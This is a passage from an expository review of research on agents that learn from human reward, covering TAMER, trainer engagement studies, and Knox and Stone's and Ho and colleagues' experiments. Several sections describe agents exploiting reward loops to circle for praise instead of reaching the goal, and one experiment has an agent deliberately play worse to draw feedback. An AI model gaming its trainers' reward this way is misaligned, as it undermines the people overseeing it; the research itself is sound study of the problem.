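The averages are also unstable because there were only nine trainers. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which alone raised that game's average by about 90 lines.

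The features were hand-made, and a good description of the board makes learning much easier. Some of the other methods used the same features and reached far higher scores, so Knox and Stone looked elsewhere for the cause of TAMER's low peak. They suspected the fixed step size, which also seemed to limit ordinary reinforcement learners in Tetris. Another possibility was that 22 features are enough to describe a good policy but not to predict a trainer's reward accurately.

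They also reported that TAMER, unlike earlier learners of its type, did not get worse after its performance peaked. The evidence for this comes from training by one of the two researchers, because most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by then, so their agents could no longer change. In the later experiments that introduced COACH, TAMER did unlearn good behaviour on a robot.

### A car in a valley

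The second test, in 2009, was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car starts in a valley between two hills. The car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of one of them. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so this test needed the credit method. A run scores −1 for every time step, so a faster climb means a higher score. TAMER did not receive this score, but the trainers knew the aim was to reach the top quickly.

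Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 runs up the hill. Knox and Stone counted the first agent as practice and reported results for the other two. They compared TAMER with Sarsa, which learned from the programmed score using the same kind of linear model. They tuned one version, Sarsa-3, for the best total score after three runs and another, Sarsa-20, for the best total after 20, with at least 50 rounds of tuning for each.

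On average, TAMER did better than Sarsa-3 throughout. It beat Sarsa-20 for the first five runs, and then the two performed about equally well. Over the whole session, TAMER's agents used fewer time steps than either version of Sarsa. This comparison is more convincing than the one for Tetris, because Knox and Stone ran both methods themselves and tuned Sarsa carefully.

Results varied widely between trainers. Agents taught by the best five consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups from the results, so some of the gap is probably luck. The best group would look good even if all the trainers were equally skilled. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about non-specialists in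 general.

These trainers had also learned the task before they taught it. The AI students and researchers were told to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like, and not to settle for a car that merely reached the top. TAMER's early lead reflects knowledge that people already had, while Sarsa had to learn everything by driving. TAMER is designed to use such knowledge, but its advantage depends on a trainer who can recognise good driving.

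### When trainers stop

In the Tetris study, the total feedback people gave per game rose until the third game, as the games grew longer. It then dropped sharply, although the games lasted about as long as before. Most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better.

Cobot's designers had suggested that users stop giving feedback when they are satisfied, but the Tetris trainers stopped because they expected no further improvement, so they may still have thought the agent played badly. Feedback in Tetris rose and then fell, which fits both the rise in Sophie's Kitchen and the decline among Cobot's users. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues later described it as a general finding that people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little afterwards.

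If people ease off because they think they have taught enough, someone who doesn't know they are teaching might keep giving feedback for longer. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this with university students who gave feedback to a TAMER agent as it played Tetris. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback, and 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. Some of the researchers expected the students who knew they were teaching to ease off once the agent played reasonably well. Others expected them to be more engaged and give more feedback.

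Over 720 placements, the two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and produced agents that played about equally well. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. These favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1 for the amount of feedback and by 4.28 to 1 for the agents' play. This is moderate evidence that people don't need to be deceived about their role to give useful feedback. It fits TAMER's assumption that a key press is a judgement of what the agent did, but the two groups could have given similar amounts of feedback while rewarding different moves.

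The wording of the instructions may matter more. In this experiment, the instructions told students to press a key "if" the agent had made a good or bad move, and they gave a lot of feedback. In the team's next experiment, students were told to press a key only if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and those who trained the same kind of agent gave less. Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed. But if a small change in wording can alter how often people respond, researchers should be careful about treating the amount of feedback as a measure of what people think of the agent.

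### Misbehaving to get attention

In the second experiment, Knox, Glass and colleagues tried to keep trainers active by making the agent play worse when they responded less often. The program tracked how often the trainer had responded, giving most weight to the last few placements. If a trainer had responded to every placement and then skipped one, this frequency fell from 1 to 0.2. The lower it was, the more likely the agent was to choose a move that it predicted the trainer would dislike.

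Thirty students trained this agent, and 19 trained an ordinary TAMER agent that always chose the move with the highest predicted reward. A third group, also of 30, trained agents that misbehaved at the same times as the agent of a matched student in the first group, so the misbehaviour did not depend on their own trainer. The third group let the researchers separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play as a response to silence.

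Across all the students, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The ordinary agents learned to play better than those in either misbehaving group. The team turned the misbehaviour off for the tests, so the misbehaving groups' lower scores reflect worse learning and not just deliberate bad moves.

The researchers then looked only at students whose agents had learned to clear more than 10 lines per game, since an agent that always plays badly has no good behaviour to depart from. Among these students, those whose agents reacted to silence gave the most feedback, though the difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

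Knox, Glass and colleagues take this as evidence that misbehaviour can draw more feedback from a trainer. However, the way students were selected for the analysis might explain the result. Sixteen of the 19 students with ordinary agents remained in the analysis, but only 10 of the 30 matched pairs did, because both students in a pair had to succeed with an agent that sometimes played badly on purpose. Those who succeeded may have been unusually diligent trainers who would have given more feedback anyway.

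The experiment is better evidence that more feedback would not necessarily have helped. The researchers suspected that feedback on bad moves taught the agents to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when they needed to tell the best moves from merely good ones. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. Average scores can also be misleading in this kind of study. Late in training, 47 of the 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines per game and 23 cleared at most one, with very few in between.

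### Showing trainers a score

Li, Hung and colleagues tried to motivate trainers by showing them more about the agent (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, 2013). They put a Tetris agent online and let 51 people train it as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen people used the ordinary display. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The remaining 19 saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

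The program based this uncertainty on how different the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. Any feedback on a board therefore reduced the uncertainty for similar boards, whether or not the feedback was sensible.

| Compared with the ordinary display | Past scores shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed during training | +565% | +274% |
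| Key presses | +165% | +390% |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent (ordinary display: 927) | 1,242 | 645 |

Both charts led people to train longer and press the keys more in total. But by these figures, trainers who saw past scores pressed only about 40% as often per piece as those with the ordinary display. Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart pressed about 30% more often per piece, and their agents finished with the lowest average score.

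Li and colleagues explain this with the management saying "you get what you measure". In their view, trainers tried to improve whichever measure they saw, by raising the score or shrinking the uncertainty bar. As support, they found that trainers with the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with a tall mound in the middle, where feedback probably taught the agent little about good play. In their 2015 article, they simulated a trainer influenced by the chart and showed that such distraction could lower performance.

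The explanation is plausible, particularly since any key press would shrink the bar. But the differences in the agents' final scores were not statistically significant, so the harm may not be real. The study gives stronger evidence that a chart can greatly increase the amount of feedback than that it changes how well the agent learns.

All these agents played far better than the first TAMER agents, which had averaged about 66 lines in their third game. The later agents used 46 features instead of 22, and their trainers had a week to train them.

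A much larger study later tested whether competition would have a similar effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72 and including 352 children, train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Everyone could see their own agent's past scores, and some could also see how it ranked against the agents of family or friends training alongside them.

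Visitors who saw the rankings gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05, with a small effect size of 0.10). Their agents also scored a little higher, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Asking some visitors to use facial expressions as well as the keys did not noticeably reduce how often they pressed the keys, although the agent learned only from the key presses.

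## When maximising human reward keeps the agent from its goal

Like TAMER's designers, the designers of all the earlier systems kept the agent's horizon short. They discounted human reward more heavily than is usual when a program supplies the reward, where γ is rarely below 0.9. None of them had explained why human reward should need such short horizons, and Knox and Stone had to write to the researchers behind three of the earlier papers to learn which values they had used.

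A trainer must teach an agent with a short horizon every step, whereas an agent that plans ahead might only need to learn where the goal is. It could then find a shorter route than the trainer knew, or a new one if something blocked the old one. In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* began a series of experiments on whether agents can plan ahead with human reward. Maximising that reward is not the same as achieving the trainer's goal. If the trainer wants a robot to walk to a water hole, for example, the robot can collect a lot of reward without ever reaching the water.

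### Praise for agents that fail

Knox and Stone checked two of their own TAMER studies for the positive bias seen in Sophie's players. The studies included 27 people who had trained Tetris agents and 19 who had trained Mountain Car agents. For each trainer, they separately totalled the positive and negative reward given over the session. Forty-five of the 46 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other, a Mountain Car trainer, had given equal amounts.

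Most of that count is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that learns well deserves praise for most of what it does. Stronger evidence comes from eight Tetris trainers who all gave more reward than punishment, even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game and in many cases averaged less than one. A badly played game can contain some sensible moves, so some of this praise was deserved, but it is hard to believe that most of the moves were good.

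A pilot study found the same tendency with recordings. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people clips of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them clear failures, and asked them to press one key for good and another for bad. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.71 for a robot with a plain face and 2.65 for one with a cute face. The difference between the faces may be due to chance (p = 0.061).

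### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose the robot in the corridor stands on the right-hand square, next to the dock. Its trainer presses plus once for every step to the right, including the step into the dock, and does nothing when the robot steps left. The robot has learned to predict these rewards and counts no press as zero.

The robot can enter the dock, collect 1 and end the run. Or it can step back for 0, step forward again for 1, and keep going. Stepping back and forth for ever is worth

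0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

| γ | Value of stepping back and forth | Presses of plus at the dock that would make finishing better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 50 |
| 1 | Infinite | No number is enough |

A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that earns net positive reward each time round. Knox and Stone give the same arithmetic in general form. If a loop averages 0.5 reward per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its total discounted reward is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A pleased trainer might press the key three or four times when the robot reaches the dock, but would hardly press it 50 times. At γ = 1 the loop's total reward is infinite and reaching the goal ends the stream of reward, so a reward-maximising agent will never finish, however large the reward for finishing.

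The trainer in this example taught in a natural way, praising progress and ignoring steps back. Giving one minus for each step back would bring the loop's total reward to zero, but in a larger world the trainer would have to do the same for every loop the agent could find, and Knox and Stone doubted that people could do this. Programmers who wrote reward functions by hand had already run into such loops in the 1990s, but nobody had connected them with people's tendency to praise.

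### Nineteen trainers replayed

The first test reused the records of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. Knox and Stone fitted a fixed model of each trainer's reward, then let a reinforcement learner practise on each model for 4,000 runs at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. A run stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result: the car never reached the top in the last 500 runs. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many agents drove well early on and then abruptly got worse, as one would expect if they had just discovered a loop that earned them reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and each was repeatedly driving roughly the same circuit.

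Because the models stayed fixed, only the discount factor can explain the difference. But the trainers had originally taught TAMER agents, which maximise only immediate reward. If they had seen an agent that kept circling, they might have rewarded it differently.

### A robot frog looks for water

To allow for this, Knox and Stone needed people to train far-sighted agents live. They built an agent, later named VI-TAMER, that joins TAMER's model of the trainer to value iteration, a standard planning method. While the trainer presses keys, one part of the program updates the predicted reward Ĥ(s, a). Another part, which has a map of the world, keeps a value for every square and revises it by the rule

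V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. Repeating the rule spreads the value of a well-rewarded square to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. The agent takes the action with the highest total in the brackets. At γ = 0 the second term disappears and the agent behaves like TAMER.

The program went through all the squares about 40 times between moves, so it could adopt a nearly perfect plan for its current model of the trainer within a few moves. If such an agent fails, the likely cause is the quantity it maximises, not slow learning.

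Knox and Stone recruited trainers online to teach "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water as fast as possible. The frog moved once every 0.8 seconds through a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest route to the water took 19 moves. The trainers first steered the frog to the water themselves three times and had a practice session. In the real session they had one key for reward and one for punishment, which they could use as they liked. A run ended when the frog reached the water, and the session ended after five runs or 300 moves.

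Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to agents with different discount factors, which left 10 trainers at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, and 7 each at 0.99 and 1. Success fell as γ rose. The rate of full success was significantly higher at γ = 0 than at 1 (p = 0.0006) or 0.9 (p = 0.03). The group sizes and p-values imply that all ten trainers at γ = 0 got the frog to the water five times, compared with seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1.

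The trainers adapted, as Knox and Stone had suspected. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the frog hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

Within each group, the trainers whose frogs never reached the water had all given a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the trainers whose frogs did, although one would normally expect the better agent to receive more praise. The ratio that separated failure from success also fell as γ rose, so trainers whose agents gave more weight to future reward had to punish more relative to reward for the frog to reach the water.

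Most trainers did not become harsh enough to remove the loops. When Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models after training, they found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. Some of these loops may come more from the program than from the trainer. The model spread each reward slightly to neighbouring squares, and even bumping into a wall counts as a loop if the model predicts a small reward for it. Either kind of loop can still trap the agent, because it maximises the model's predictions.

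### Sending the frog back to the start

The problem arises because reaching the goal stops the flow of reward. In 2013, Knox and Stone changed the task in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* so that reward could continue after the goal. When the frog reached the water, it reappeared at the start, and the agent treated reward on the next trip as a result of reaching the water. In reinforcement learning, a task that goes on like this is called continuing, and one that stops at the goal is called episodic.

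Suppose the robot in the corridor reappears on the middle square each time it reaches the dock. If it always goes right, it now receives a reward of 1 at every step. At γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 100, compared with about 50 for stepping back and forth, so maximising reward takes the robot to the dock.

The change also protects against a trainer who is too generous by the same amount at every step. In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, the constant adds more to policies that take longer. If the trainer praises some loop more per step than the route to the goal, the agent will still choose the loop, even in a continuing task.

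Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment with the continuing task and 107 new trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the frog to the water five times within 300 moves, and at γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did. Only 12 of 23 did at γ = 1, but that setting makes little sense for an endless task, because every policy with positive average reward then has infinite value. Below 1, the discount factor made no significant difference to success. At γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful frogs now had more generous trainers.

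VI-TAMER with γ = 0.99 was the first agent to learn far-sightedly from live human reward. Knox and Stone ran the episodic and continuing experiments at different times, so the comparison between them is imperfect. The two versions of the task are identical for an agent with γ = 0, yet the later trainers did somewhat worse with that agent. The difference could be chance, but if the later trainers were weaker, the experiment understates how much the continuing task helped.

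### Learning where the goal is

An agent that reaches the water may have learned where the water is, or only which way to turn at each square. Knox and Stone tried to find out which, using the agents that had succeeded five times in the continuing task.

The first test started each frog from ten different squares off the shortest route and gave it 100 moves to reach the water. The frog might never have visited some of these squares in training, so one that had learned only a list of correct turns could easily get lost. Agents with higher discount factors did better, and 18 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water from all ten squares. Some of this advantage may have come from experience, since agents with different discount factors may have visited different parts of the maze while they learned.

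The harder test put an obstacle on the shortest route, two squares below the water, so a frog had to leave the path its trainer had taught it.

| γ | Successful agents tested | Agents that found a way round |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Not given | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

A TAMER agent fails here because it has learned only how much the trainer liked each move, and no one has praised the moves of the detour. A far-sighted agent can accept several unpraised moves if they lead back to a region with plenty of reward. Still, ten of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 did not find the detour. A trainer's reward need not describe the goal. Many people seem to press plus for a move they would have made themselves and minus for any other, and such reward describes a route, whatever the agent's discount factor. The results show that far-sighted agents can learn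 something about the goal from human reward, but not that they do so reliably.

### Planning close to home

In a maze of 30 squares, a program can update every square many times between moves. Most real tasks have too many states for that, so the program will spend most of its effort on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a second version of the agent, aVI-TAMER, to test the effect of this limit. It plans by repeatedly simulating sequences of 40 moves from its current square, so it updates nearby squares far more often than distant ones.

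In the continuing task at γ = 0.99, the agent did much worse with the local planner. The 19 agents that used it first reached the water after 272 moves on average, compared with 93 for the 22 agents that used the original planner. The local planner also made fewer updates, but Knox and Stone doubted that this mattered much, because four times as many updates would have let it search less than one move deeper.

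They blamed positive bias again. Every square starts with a value of zero. If the trainer's reward is mostly positive, each update tends to raise a square's value, so the squares the agent considers most often soon have higher values than those it has barely considered. The agent then stays near them and considers them even more. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the water, because the agent never gets there. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, since squares far from the agent's path often still had their starting value of zero.

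Starting every square with a high value would make unexplored places look attractive, but the agent would then wander through much of the maze against its trainer's wishes and seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone later suggested, but did not test, a milder version in which the agent starts by assuming roughly average reward everywhere.

With the local planner, agents no longer clearly succeeded more often in the continuing task than in the episodic one. The continuing task may have made good behaviour more stable. Among agents that found the shortest route early in training, four of 11 later lapsed in the continuing task, compared with seven of nine in the episodic one, but the numbers are too small to be sure (p = 0.09).

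A replay of the 19 Mountain Car models gave similar results. The learner there also updated mainly the states it visited. When Knox and Stone made the task continuing, the car reached the top sooner at every discount factor γ from 0.3 upwards, by about 153 steps per run at 0.99. But performance still fell steadily once γ rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9. The best setting, 0.7, beat γ = 0 by only 8.4 steps, which could easily be chance.

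### A pit near the start

One crude way to defeat positive circuits in an episodic task is to punish everything. An agent that loses reward at every step will take the quickest way out, and the only way out of the frog's maze was the water. Constant punishment may have helped some trainers of episodic agents, which would make the continuing task look less useful than it is.

To rule it out, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version, falling in also ended the run, so a frog that received only punishment would head for the pit. In many real tasks, failure can likewise end the task much sooner than success, as when a car crashes early in a journey.

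Knox and Stone tested both planners on both versions of the task, again at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of the four groups. With the full planner, more agents reached the water ten times in the continuing version (p < 0.0001), and they first got there sooner (p = 0.01). With the local planner, the two versions again did not differ significantly. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to increase the continuing version's advantage for these agents, but it did not.

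In the episodic version, the local planner beat the full one at reaching the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the worse planner was less likely to find the positive circuits that trapped the better one. As they put it, "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it." It is therefore risky to judge a way of using human reward by testing it on a weak learner, which may behave well only until it gets better at maximising reward.

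### Other ways out

Knox and Stone recommend that an agent learning from human reward should either be short-sighted or treat its task as continuing. For practical use they favour short-sighted learning, because the agent must plan locally in most realistic tasks. They see far-sighted learning as more promising for research.

Another remedy, which they mention but did not test, is to let the agent keep receiving reward after it has finished. A similar idea appears in imitation learning, in which a program learns a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Some of these programs give only positive rewards, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows how an agent can then earn more by looping than by completing the expert's task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) has the program also learn a reward for the state after a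 run ends, so that finishing can earn reward beyond the last step.

Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the trainer's feedback instead. When their version of TAMER detects that a person is praising bad moves too often, it randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In a few small tests, it outscored ordinary TAMER when the feedback was too positive. But it detects undeserved praise by comparing it with a programmed reward, which an agent that learns only from a person doesn't have.

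Asking people for comparisons does not remove the loops, because a set of choices does not determine the overall level of reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) learned scores for actions from simulated choices in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that planned for the highest total score with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step, as TAMER does. The planning agent never ends its episode if the best loop has a positive total, and always ends it if every loop has a negative total. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

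*MONA* (2025) proposes short-sighted learning as a way to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn reward in ways the overseer did not intend. The agent is trained on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much each action improves its future prospects. Later reward never counts towards an earlier action, so training gives the agent no incentive to learn a strategy whose point the overseer cannot see. As in TAMER, the foresight has to come from the person, so the agent also misses good plans that the overseer fails to recognise.

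## Reward and punishment as messages

Knox and Stone treated positive circuits as a fault to engineer around. Mark Ho, then a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues used the same loops to find out what trainers mean by a reward. A trainer who uses rewards as incentives should avoid rewarding a learner for walking in circles, but one who uses them to say which actions are right may leave such a loop in place, because it does no harm to a learner that understands the message. Ho, Littman and colleagues reported the first experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), and Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported the full series of seven in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

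### Incentives and signals

Under the incentive hypothesis, the trainer expects the learner to add up feedback over time and look for the behaviour with the highest total. Under the communication hypothesis, the trainer expects the learner to try to work out which policy the trainer has in mind. Ho and colleagues call this second kind of learner action-signalling.

An action-signalling learner starts with a probability for every policy the trainer might want. Suppose it takes an action and receives feedback f, a number from −1 to 1. It multiplies the probability of each policy that agrees with the action by

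1 / (1 + e^(−2f))

and the probability of each policy that disagrees by 1 / (1 + e^(2f)). It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the corridor robot thinks left and right are equally likely to be correct in the middle square, praise of 0.5 for going right raises the probability of "right" to 73%, and a second helping raises it to 88%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing.

The two hypotheses predict the same feedback when there is only one choice to teach, such as whether to press a lever. To separate them, Ho and colleagues built a garden of tiles in a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right, in four moves. The other four tiles are flower beds.

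Suppose the trainer gives 0.5 for each correct move and −0.5 for each wrong one. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the flowers, back to the start. Each loop earns four praises, including one for leaving the flower bed, and two scoldings. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 17, compared with about 2 for going straight to the house. A trainer who uses rewards as incentives therefore has to praise the early steps less or punish the detour more, while one who uses them as signals has no reason to change anything.

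### A school of 24 dogs

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which together covered every possible move in the garden. They chose a response to each move on a sliding scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Nobody saw a dog react to feedback, so the experiment recorded only what people thought each move deserved.

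For 36 of the 39, the six moves of the loop had a positive total, with an average of 1.20. Ho and colleagues also asked about various mixtures of reward and punishment, and 35 people said a dog would prefer four praises and two scoldings to nothing. So most trainers did not seem to think dogs ignore later rewards.

These loops arose even though feedback over all 24 moves was almost exactly neutral, averaging −0.03. A trainer can create a loop without the positive bias that Knox and Stone blamed for their frogs' loops, by rewarding each right step as much as they punish each wrong one.

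"Communication" might describe praise better than electric shocks, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people and two new scales. One offered only physical treatment (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other only words. The feedback contained at least one loop for 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

### What individual trainers did

The two mathematical models describe learners, and Ho and colleagues did not fit either one to the trainers. They studied individual trainers in two other ways. First, they computed the policy that would earn the most reward from each trainer's feedback and checked whether it went in circles. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy went in circles for 38 of the 39 trainers.

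Ho and colleagues also grouped people whose feedback was similar. In the 2019 analysis, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and the remaining eight fell into smaller groups. (The 2015 analysis, which measured similarity differently, gave groups of 17, 17 and 5.) The researchers found only one person whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximising learner.

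Neither hypothesis predicted that some trainers would reward the path itself. Their feedback creates even simpler loops, since a dog can collect praise by walking back and forth. But it would also confuse an action-signalling learner, which would be praised for both directions and could not tell which the trainer wanted. These trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have expected the dog to recognise path tiles as a type. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against interpreting feedback as incentives for a far-sighted learner than for interpreting it as the specific message "that move was correct".

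In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, a Brown thesis on the early experiments, Ho checked whether experience made a difference. Dog owners and parents left loops about as large as everyone else's. Ho suggested that the tendency might be innate, but a comparison among 39 people could easily miss an effect of experience. Even if experience had no effect, that would not show where the tendency came from.

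### One dog that improves

People might reward each step at first and withdraw the rewards later, as someone setting incentives sensibly would. In the next two experiments, each trainer taught a single dog that seemed to learn over several days. Trainers believed the dog was responding to their feedback, but its moves were fixed in advance and feedback had no effect. After a run of perfect days, the dog suddenly walked the six-step loop.

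| Situation | Trainers | Trainers whose loop total was positive | Average loop total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate dogs, one move each | 39 | 36 | 1.20 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | 24 | 0.67 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | 21 | 0.19 |

The last average is not clearly different from zero. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog kept performing well, which is relevant to whether feedback depends on the learner's current policy. Ho and colleagues emphasise that these rewards never reached zero, and that other loops may still have given a net reward when this one no longer did.

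The result is less one-sided than the first experiment's. About half the trainers ended with feedback that gave the dog no net reward for this loop. They may have been weaning the dog off rewards or have stopped repeating a message it had evidently understood. Ho also found large differences between trainers that the average did not show. Only 17 of the 41 clearly reduced their rewards over the perfect days, and three of those stopped rewarding altogether.

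### Learners that go after the praise

In the last three experiments the learners were real programs that changed with each piece of feedback. Each experiment had 180 trainers, divided among six learners. Two learners were action-signalling and four maximised reward. Of those four, two learned by trial and error and two planned with a map of the garden. In each pair, one had neutral expectations and the other had optimistic ones that made untried moves look attractive. Training lasted ten days, with up to ten moves a day. In one experiment the dogs moved at random a fifth of the time, and in another they never did. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy, Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud on the carpet.

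In simulations, a fixed strategy that rewarded reaching the house and punished entering flower beds and stepping backward taught all six learners the task. But the human trainers had much more success with the action-signalling learners. The reward-maximising ones learned to stay on the path about as well, but then often kept walking around for more praise instead of going inside.

Ho gives counts for an early version of the experiment without random moves. They show how many trainers had a dog that reached the house in four moves on at least one day:

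| Learner | Trainers with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signalling, every policy equally likely at first | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signalling, expecting some tiles to be good or bad | 26 of 28 |
| Trial and error, neutral | 26 of 30 |
| Planning, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Planning, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Trial and error, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

Most trainers of the neutral reward-maximisers achieved at least one perfect day, though this is a low standard. In 2019, Ho and colleagues argued that these learners succeed because they are worse at maximising reward than the optimistic ones. They stick with actions that have already earned praise, while the optimistic learners keep exploring until they find a loop that earns it repeatedly. Knox and Stone had suspected the same when their weaker planner outperformed the stronger one.

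### Whether trainers corrected themselves

A trainer who sees a dog circling for treats could stop rewarding the early steps. Ho and colleagues compared the rewards for those steps across learners and found no sign that people reduced them more for reward-maximising dogs. In the two dog experiments, some of the differences went slightly the other way. Ho and colleagues concluded that people keep trying to communicate even when it visibly fails.

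Ho's thesis had reached a different conclusion about dogs that made no random moves. Several trainers wrote that they changed their feedback after realising the dog was trying to get more rewards out of them. Among trainers whose reward-maximising dogs had a perfect day, rewards for the early steps fell until the loops disappeared.

The thesis analysis includes only trainers who succeeded, and a trainer could hardly succeed for long with a reward-maximising dog without removing the loops. Rewards also tend to fall over time whatever the learner does, so a fall before success may not be a reaction to circling. The 2019 comparison includes all trainers, so it is the better guide to what a typical trainer does, but an average can hide a minority who understood the problem. The optimistic dogs also had different starting values in the two versions.

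Knox and Stone's frog trainers did become harsher with far-sighted agents, but Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of reward and punishment, which shifts towards punishment whenever an agent behaves badly. Ho and colleagues measured the reward for correct steps, which is what lets an agent keep gaining by repeating a loop.

### A dog that cares only about now

The contrast between incentives and communication is less sharp than it appears. If an action-signalling learner starts with every policy equally likely, then under the formula above it chooses, in each square, the action with the highest total feedback, regardless of where that action leads. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up co-written by Ho, showed that a version that averages the feedback instead is Q-learning with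 a discount factor of 0.

Trainers who leave loops may therefore be sending messages, or they may be setting incentives for a learner they assume is short-sighted. Ho and colleagues' question about scoldings and praises provides only partial evidence against the second possibility, because a person can believe that a dog would enjoy four praises after two scoldings without believing that it would plan a walk through the flower beds to get them.

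Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs that used Q-learning with different settings. Each dog started on the rightmost of four tiles, next to its door, and had to learn to go right from every tile. The trainer first had to lure the dog away from the door so that it would visit the other tiles. An ideal trainer who knew exactly how the dog learned would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's discount factor. People did better with dogs that discounted the future heavily and learned quickly, but they fell short of the ideal. Showing trainers how each possible response would change the dog's estimates helped only slightly.

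So people can teach a learner that treats feedback as reward, provided it gives most weight to immediate reward. This fits Knox and Stone's results and TAMER's design. A trainer's success with a dog that interprets feedback as a signal about its actions therefore does not by itself show that the trainer was communicating.

### How far the results reach

All seven of Ho and colleagues' experiments used the same nine-tile map and recruited online workers, who earned a dollar or two in the first experiments. These trainers gave up nothing when they handed out treats, whereas a parent or dog owner who has to provide a reward for every step may cut back sooner. People may also have assumed that a dog would get tired or want to go indoors, and so would not keep circling for a small net reward, but the programmed dogs had no such wishes. Knox and Stone also found loops in most of their frog trainers'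 feedback, so the finding that people create them does not rest on this map alone.

The instructions may also have shaped the feedback. People were told that the dogs should end up in the house, keep to the path and stay out of the garden. Because this included two rules about where to walk as well as a goal, a person who praised every step on the path was following the instructions. Changing the labels on the scale did not test this, because both versions kept the same task.

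The scale was also the trainers' only way to communicate with the dog. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports on 104 pairs of people who played a teaching game in which the teacher could write messages. Teachers began by describing what was good or bad and moved towards praise and criticism as the learner's score improved. About 63% of games contained evaluative messages and 34% descriptive ones. With a human learner and a free choice of words, teachers still used evaluation, but they did not rely on it to explain the task from scratch.

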